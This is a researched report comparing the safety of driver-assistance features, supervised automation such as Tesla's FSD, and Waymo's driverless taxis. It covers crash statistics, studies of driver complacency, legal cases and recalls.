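Inattention could also cause crashes that AEB does not prevent, such as those caused by failing to give way at a junction. Quasi-induced exposure would miss these. PARTS's mileage study could have detected them by comparing all crashes per mile, but it covered only rear-end and road-departure crashes. The PARTS data on pedestrian crashes are partly reassuring, because every car with pedestrian AEB also had ordinary AEB, and these cars hit somewhat fewer pedestrians than others did.

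### The slow replacement of old cars

MITRE reports that automatic emergency braking (AEB), pedestrian AEB and lane-departure warning had each reached more than 90% of new vehicles by model year 2023. Most people drive older cars, so the benefit arrives slowly. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in American cars in the 1995 model year and became standard on all new models in 2017. Mueller doesn't expect it to be in 95% of cars on the road until the 2030s.

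Suppose no cars have AEB at first, but every new car comes with it and owners replace one car in 16 each year. After eight years, half of all cars would have AEB. If it halves each car's rear-end strikes and all cars cover the same distance, the national total of these strikes would then be down by a quarter. The full benefit would take another eight years. Improvements to AEB spread through the fleet in the same way, so if NHTSA delays its stricter standard from 2029 to 2031, some cars sold in those two years with less capable AEB will still be on the road in the 2040s.

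## Cars that drive while a person supervises

A driver using lane centering and adaptive cruise control must watch the system drive well for hours, then step in within seconds when it makes a mistake, which ordinary driving does not require. The risk of a crash depends on how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure. Making the system more reliable can make the driver more likely to miss the failures that still occur.

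A supervised car can be most dangerous when it is reliable enough for its driver to relax but not reliable enough to drive alone. Some invented figures show how. If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its alert driver fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of them, the car crashes once every million miles. If a better system makes one every 100,000 miles, but its relaxed driver fails to correct 1 in 5, the car crashes every 500,000 miles, twice as often. A system that made only one every 10 million miles would crash less often than either, even if its driver never corrected it.

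### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
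3. An alarm can watch instead, but someone must notice if the alarm fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time.
4. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An expert who has only monitored a plant for years may control it like a novice.
5. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. Someone who has to act at once can't do that.
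6. Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

The points about attention and awareness also apply to driving. A driver who looks up from a phone has to work out where the other cars are and what their own car is about to do, while travelling 30 metres a second on a motorway. The point about fading skill applies less for now, because most drivers still do much of their driving by hand, but that could change. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from manual work that their successors would never acquire.

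Bainbridge also argued that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build a process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In a car, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can provide part of that response if it stays active while the supervised system is driving.

### Experiments on complacency

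Psychologists call insufficient checking of a machine "complacency". Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it with volunteers who performed two tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers with no other tasks caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having another task, and a driver supervising a car can easily turn to a phone.

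Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on how performance changes as a machine takes over more of a task. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while it worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from interpreting information to selecting actions, which level 2 systems do continuously.

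Many of these experiments used simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Training and experience may protect people, but car buyers get no comparable training.

In an experiment closer to real driving, Victor and colleagues (2018) put 76 people in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour. At the end, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automation ignored. The drivers knew the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

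### The BMW and Nissan studies

If supervised automation prevents crashes, cars that have it should crash less than cars with only AEB and lane-departure prevention. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, looked for this difference in insurance claims. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and AEB. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's level 2 system ProPILOT Assist, made no further difference.

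For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with collision warning and AEB, and 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's level 2 system again brought no further reduction. The larger reduction may have little to do with cruise control, because those cars also had a better form of AEB that used a camera as well as radar.

Many insurance claims come from low-speed bumps, which these systems could not have prevented. Jessica Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states in *Convenience or safety system* (2024) to study rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often per mile than Rogues without crash avoidance features. The reduction was 49% for Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control.

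To test whether this apparent benefit came from the automation, Cicchino, head of research at IIHS, also checked slower roads, where drivers seldom use it. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance feature. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

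| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0 to 45) | 43% lower (20 to 59) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower (0 to 44) | 31% lower (7 to 49) |

The apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was mostly off, so something else about the cars or their owners probably caused much of it. Better headlights are one possible cause. Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones (IIHS, 2024). Consistent with this, the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has tail lights.

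Cicchino's data may also hide some benefit from the automation, because they give the total distance the cars travelled but not which roads they used. If people who bought ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less. They would also have had more exposure to motorway crashes, which would hide some of any real benefit there. The study therefore does not show that the system prevents crashes, but it does not rule this out.

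The BMW results are weaker evidence that the automation helps. Cars with the level 2 system had 11% fewer lane departures than cars with lane-departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase.

These were early systems, in cars from model years 2013 to 2019, and neither IIHS nor HLDI knew whether a system was on at the time of a crash. Many may have been off. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise in which the system was never used in 28% of the cars that had it. The PARTS results, which included newer cars, also showed little sign that lane centering prevents more road departures than lane keeping alone.

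Even a very good system for motorway driving could prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. Automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already avert some of these.

### Tesla's figures

The strongest evidence for supervised automation comes from Tesla, which sells a much more ambitious level 2 system. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles city streets, traffic lights and turns as well as motorways. Tesla executives have said it makes a car up to ten times safer than a human driver.

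That figure is wrong. Kirkham and Levy (2026), in an investigation for Reuters, found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which were less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups and got a factor of about three instead of ten. Even three is too high, because Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make crash less. Tesla has since reduced its claim to seven times, but still uses the mismatched crash categories.

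Tesla argues that the best comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and its own cars driven by hand with active safety features such as AEB. That is also the comparison that matters here, because it asks what supervised automation adds to a guard. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, gives these rates of airbag crashes per million miles in North America for January to October 2025:

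| Type of road | FSD | Driven by hand, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Main road | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban through road | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
| Local street | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |

These large differences are based on 382 crashes with FSD and more than 12,000 without it. Tesla says it checked the data over several months with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. The main doubt is whether the two kinds of driving were equally difficult.

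When the table's figures for all roads are combined, the crash rate is 61% lower with FSD than when people drive by hand. But 63% of FSD miles were on motorways, which have the fewest crashes, compared with 46% of miles driven by hand. With the same mix of roads for both, the difference shrinks to 48%. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, darkness, traffic or the complexity of the situation. Adjusting for these could shrink the difference further, because drivers tend to take over when conditions look difficult.

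The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newest hardware, while the hand-driven group appears to include older Teslas. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it. If FSD creates a hazard and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as hand-driven. Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that NHTSA's crash reporting uses a 30-second limit, and that Tesla may receive no data when a severe crash destroys the car's communications.

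These biases could explain the whole result only if they made hand-driven miles look about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road, which is a large effect but not an impossible one. Tesla could largely resolve the question by offering FSD to randomly selected owners and comparing their total crashes, with FSD on or off, with those of other owners. For now, Tesla's data give some reason to think newer supervised systems may be safer than the ones IIHS studied, but they don't show by how much.

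On motorways, Tesla's cabin cameras detected signs of fatigue 67% less often per mile with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas. This is some evidence against the idea that supervising makes drivers drowsy, although Tesla did not adjust for time of day. Drivers who show no fatigue may still be distracted, for example by a phone.

Tesla has also made some of the disputed claims to European regulators. It presented its published statistics to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

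### Investigations and driver monitoring

NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and its simpler predecessor, Autopilot, in May 2026. One concerns fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal. In March it moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars. Chakraborty (2026) notes in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD on. By March it covered 58 incidents, according to Electrek.

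These investigations show that FSD makes serious mistakes that drivers do not always correct. They cannot show whether it makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how far their cars have travelled.

A third investigation concerns how well Tesla's cars monitor the driver. After a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled its cars in 2023 to improve the software that detects inattention. NHTSA is now examining whether the change was enough. Some other carmakers' systems also monitor drivers poorly. When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 level 2 systems, in March 2024, it judged 11 poor and none good.

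FSD monitors the driver through a cabin camera and the force on the steering wheel. If the driver ignores its warnings for long enough, the car slows to a stop. Tesla has asked for permission in Europe to omit hands-on-wheel reminders whenever the camera can see the driver. A camera can detect someone reading a phone, but it would not have helped the people in Victor's experiment who watched their car drive into an obstacle.

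Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would soon let people text while using FSD, calling this "kind of the killer app". Kirkham and Levy reported that, six months later, Tesla had not done so and still told drivers on its website to supervise.

### Level 3 in practice

The driver of a level 3 car does not have to keep watch, which addresses Bainbridge's point about attention. However, the driver still has to regain awareness when the car signals them to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

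Carmakers have coped with this by setting narrow operating limits. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot works only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in heavy traffic at up to 40 mph. At that speed the car can brake to a stop in its lane if the driver does not respond. The limits also make the system less useful to buyers. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Few people have used level 3, and they have used it in easy conditions, so its crash record is weak evidence of how safe it is.

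### Who takes the blame

When a supervised machine crashes, the obvious person to blame is whoever should have been watching. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame even after having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

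The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, fits this description fairly well. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. Uber, which was testing the car, had disabled its built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The test driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

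The driver in that case was paid to watch and neglected that duty. But if some inattention is predictable, a company that relies on perfect attention shares responsibility for the result.

Early reports of a crash can also be too quick to blame the automation. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) said the car was reportedly using driver assistance. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported the following month that federal investigators had confirmed the driver overrode the system.

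In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

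In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million to punish the company. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. In a supporting brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.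 If the verdict survives, carmakers will have a strong financial reason to monitor drivers closely and to prevent drivers from using supervised systems on roads the systems cannot handle.

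## Cars that drive with no one at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no supervisor whose attention can lapse, and its software has to handle every failure that a driver would otherwise catch. On city streets, the taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They have not yet driven enough miles to show how many deaths they prevent, and crash rates don't reflect some of their most serious faults, which have caused no crashes.

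### What people still do

Waymo's software does all the driving, but people decide where and when it may drive. Before opening an area, the company maps the streets in detail. The cars then compare the map with what they detect through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the operating limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator, notes that the DMV extended those limits in November 2025 to places including San Diego and Sacramento.

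When the software cannot continue, it has no driver to hand over to and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Stopping is usually a good default, but how the car stops matters. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business in 2024.

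A stopped taxi can also block a fire engine. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rules let those officials direct a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo calls this "Remote Assistance" and reports that an outside audit found it in line with the industry's best practices. The software keeps driving while the staff advise, so the service still replaces the driver. But the crash record reflects driving with the staff's help available, so it does not show how well the software would do without them.

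### The IIHS study

The best independent evidence comes from a study covering 2021 to 2024, which the insurers' institute IIHS summarised in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study's main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different kinds of incidents. NHTSA required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers generally must report to the police only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

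The researchers made the two sets of records comparable in three steps:

1. They removed hundreds of duplicate reports.
2. They removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.
3. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. If an airbag had deployed, they counted the crash. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they did not.

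Only 22% of the 736 passed the third step. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no one at the wheel.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its rate of crashes involving no other vehicle was 85% lower.

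The third step depends on judgement, but errors there could hardly explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64, so the researchers would have had to leave out about 139 by mistake. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for a count of 64 puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, while human drivers often don't report theirs.

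### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a similar comparison covering more than five times the distance. The version released in September 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. The table gives the number of Waymo cars in each kind of crash and the number Waymo would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the published reductions.

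| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

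The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, so its margin of error is wide, from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, where a car can do little about the driver behind. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, and reports in *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

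Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is the right choice for measuring safety because a taxi that braked unpredictably could cause others to hit it without being legally to blame. If that happened often, Waymo's cars should be in more rear-end crashes than human drivers, but they are in about half as many.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways (motorways). It then makes three choices that affect the result.

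The first is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is per car, so comparing it with crashes per mile for human drivers would make them look about twice as safe as they are.

Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Dense areas have more crashes per mile, so a simple county average would make the taxis look worse than drivers on the same streets.

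The last choice is to correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figure for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so the main result does not depend on the correction.

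The weighting by district is harder to check from the totals. It may help explain why Waymo and IIHS differ over San Francisco:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo's driverless miles, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower | 67.1 million |
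| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | Not covered | 87% lower | 8.6 million |

Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, so the IIHS figure for that city is based on few miles. In San Francisco, the two columns measure different things, since one includes crashes without injuries. Waymo's human benchmark there is also very high, at 6.7 injury crashes per million miles compared with 2.0 in Phoenix. If the weighting exaggerates how dangerous those streets are for human drivers, it also exaggerates Waymo's benefit. Waymo's reductions are still 71% and 65% in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the benchmarks are much lower.

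### What critics question

Waymo assesses its own safety record, but it publishes the crash list, mileage and benchmark data, so others can repeat the calculation. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published peer-reviewed versions at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The estimates have also been stable as the distance has grown. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* gives a 79% reduction in airbag crashes at 96 million miles, close to the current 82%.

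Insurance claims also suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were only slightly smaller when it compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people.

Another objection is that driverless taxis often travel empty, with no occupants to injure. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries. It cannot explain the similar reduction in airbag crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it cannot explain the reduction in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

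The driving conditions limit the comparison more seriously. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cities in the data get little or no snow. Waymo also does not adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous. The comparison therefore understates the taxis' relative safety if they do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

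The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure therefore does not cover the roads where Waymo has since had the most trouble.

### Why the number of deaths settles little

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they are rare. The American average is roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to 3.4 deaths over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's taxis were as dangerous as the average car, they would have two deaths or fewer over that distance about a third of the time, just by chance.

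In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At the death rate they used for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles.

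Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before putting them into service. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which it can drive 275 million miles in under 16 months. But the 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

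The only total for fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles comes from a weak source, a Texas law firm. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) counts three through August 2026 and notes that their causes remain unproven. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human-driven SUV hit an empty Waymo and the car behind it at high speed while the Waymo was stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

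These crashes don't suggest that the taxis are especially dangerous, but comparing three crashes with 3.4 expected deaths would be a mistake. The Dallas crash happened after June, so it falls outside the 271 million miles. The national rate includes freeways and fast rural roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the list for Waymo includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

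More driving will make it easier to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes. At the national rate, 800 million miles would bring about 10 deaths, and the chance of two or fewer would be less than 1%. If Waymo's cars had only two, luck would therefore be a poor explanation. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance about two and a half years after June 2026, or sooner if the fleet grows. Until then, the reduction in serious injuries is the best guide. It is encouraging because speeding, drink and distraction are among the most common causes of fatal crashes, and the software is designed to keep to the speed limit and cannot get drunk or look at a phone.

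### Other companies

IIHS found that Waymo is the only American company that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the others. In the 2021–2024 reports, the researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Amazon's Zoox and 10 involving all other companies.

Whether fifty crashes is a good or a bad record depends on how many miles the cars drove. Human drivers would have that many in about 12 million miles at the rate in the IIHS study, while Waymo's cars would have them in about 39 million. The reports also mix driverless trips with trips that a test driver supervised, and companies don't have to publish the mileage for each. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

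Waymo's results show that replacing human drivers can be much safer than ordinary driving on mapped city streets. But these results apply only to Waymo's cars, and a new company's cars could be far better or far worse.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped and then drove on too early.

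The fault came from two features of Waymo's software acting together. The software tries not to block priority vehicles, including buses, and had done so for some time without this problem. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. A taxi waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move off to clear the road. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles.

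Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the new version. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It decided on a recall on 2 December, after the repair was complete. The recall notice is a legal record of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo did not need to bring the cars in, because it owns them and can update them remotely.

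The remedy does not seem to have been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had made the changes.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into whether Waymo's repair of 2,895 vehicles was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo completed the repair. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one violation, a taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

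Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and we can't tell whether they do it more often than Waymo's taxis without knowing how many stopped buses the taxis encountered. But a human driver who does it has usually been careless or impatient, and a fine may change that, whereas Waymo's software kept breaking the rule after its engineers believed they had fixed the problem.

### Closed freeway lanes

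Waymo's difficulties on freeways followed a similar pattern, though the company and its regulators reacted more strongly. In April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

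Waymo took its taxis off freeways in four regions (SFist, 2026) and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and gave remote staff more scope to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The fault came back, with eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but a few days later three taxis entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the federal notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

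California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV pointed to three taxis that entered a construction site on Highway 101 and a taxi on Highway 280 that tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that there had been no collisions. It then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

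On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned taxis that did not stay stopped when police officers were directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem, and that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

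The absence of injuries is weak evidence against the ban, because there have been so few incidents. A car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people who have no reason to expect it. Stopping, the usual fallback, is also less safe on a freeway because the traffic behind is moving fast.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so a flaw in it affects every car that meets the same situation, whereas one person's mistake does not make other drivers more likely to repeat it. Six Waymo taxis misjudged closed lanes in Phoenix within nine days, and seven did so in the Bay Area in one day.

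An average crash rate can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for four weeks before Waymo withdrew it. At 4 million miles a week, this would cause about 11 extra injury crashes. Including them in Waymo's record so far would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%. Regulators therefore need to look at recent results and near misses as well as the total.

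A large fleet also exposes rare faults quickly. A problem that occurs once in a million miles would come up about once in an average American's lifetime of driving, but about four times a week in Waymo's fleet. A fix can then reach every car within days, whereas improvements to automatic emergency braking take many years to spread.

If engineers do not yet have a repair, the company can tighten its cars' operating limits instead. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But in May, SFist reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further cases of taxis driving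 into flooded areas.

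## Assisted drivers and driverless cars compared

Waymo's taxis have 68% fewer crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary human drivers, many of whom drive old cars that cannot brake automatically. Driverless taxis are still much safer per mile in a fairer comparison, with people driving modern cars that have guards such as automatic braking on the same roads. But guards prevent far more harm across the United States today, because tens of millions of cars have them and Waymo's taxis do less than 0.01% of the country's driving.

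### Insurance claims against newer cars

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Swiss Re and Waymo, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues). It counted third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury that the insured car allegedly caused. The study compared Waymo's cars with all human-driven cars in the same areas and with a "latest-generation" group that had modern assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, gives the results for 25.3 million driverless miles. The expected counts below follow from the published reductions.

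| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected, all cars | Expected, newer cars | Reduction against all cars | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 75 | 64 | 88% | 86% |
| Injury | 2 | 25 | 20 | 92% | 90% |

The newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Guards probably explain some of that, though people who drive newer cars may also differ from other drivers. The difference in claims between the newer cars and Waymo's is much larger.

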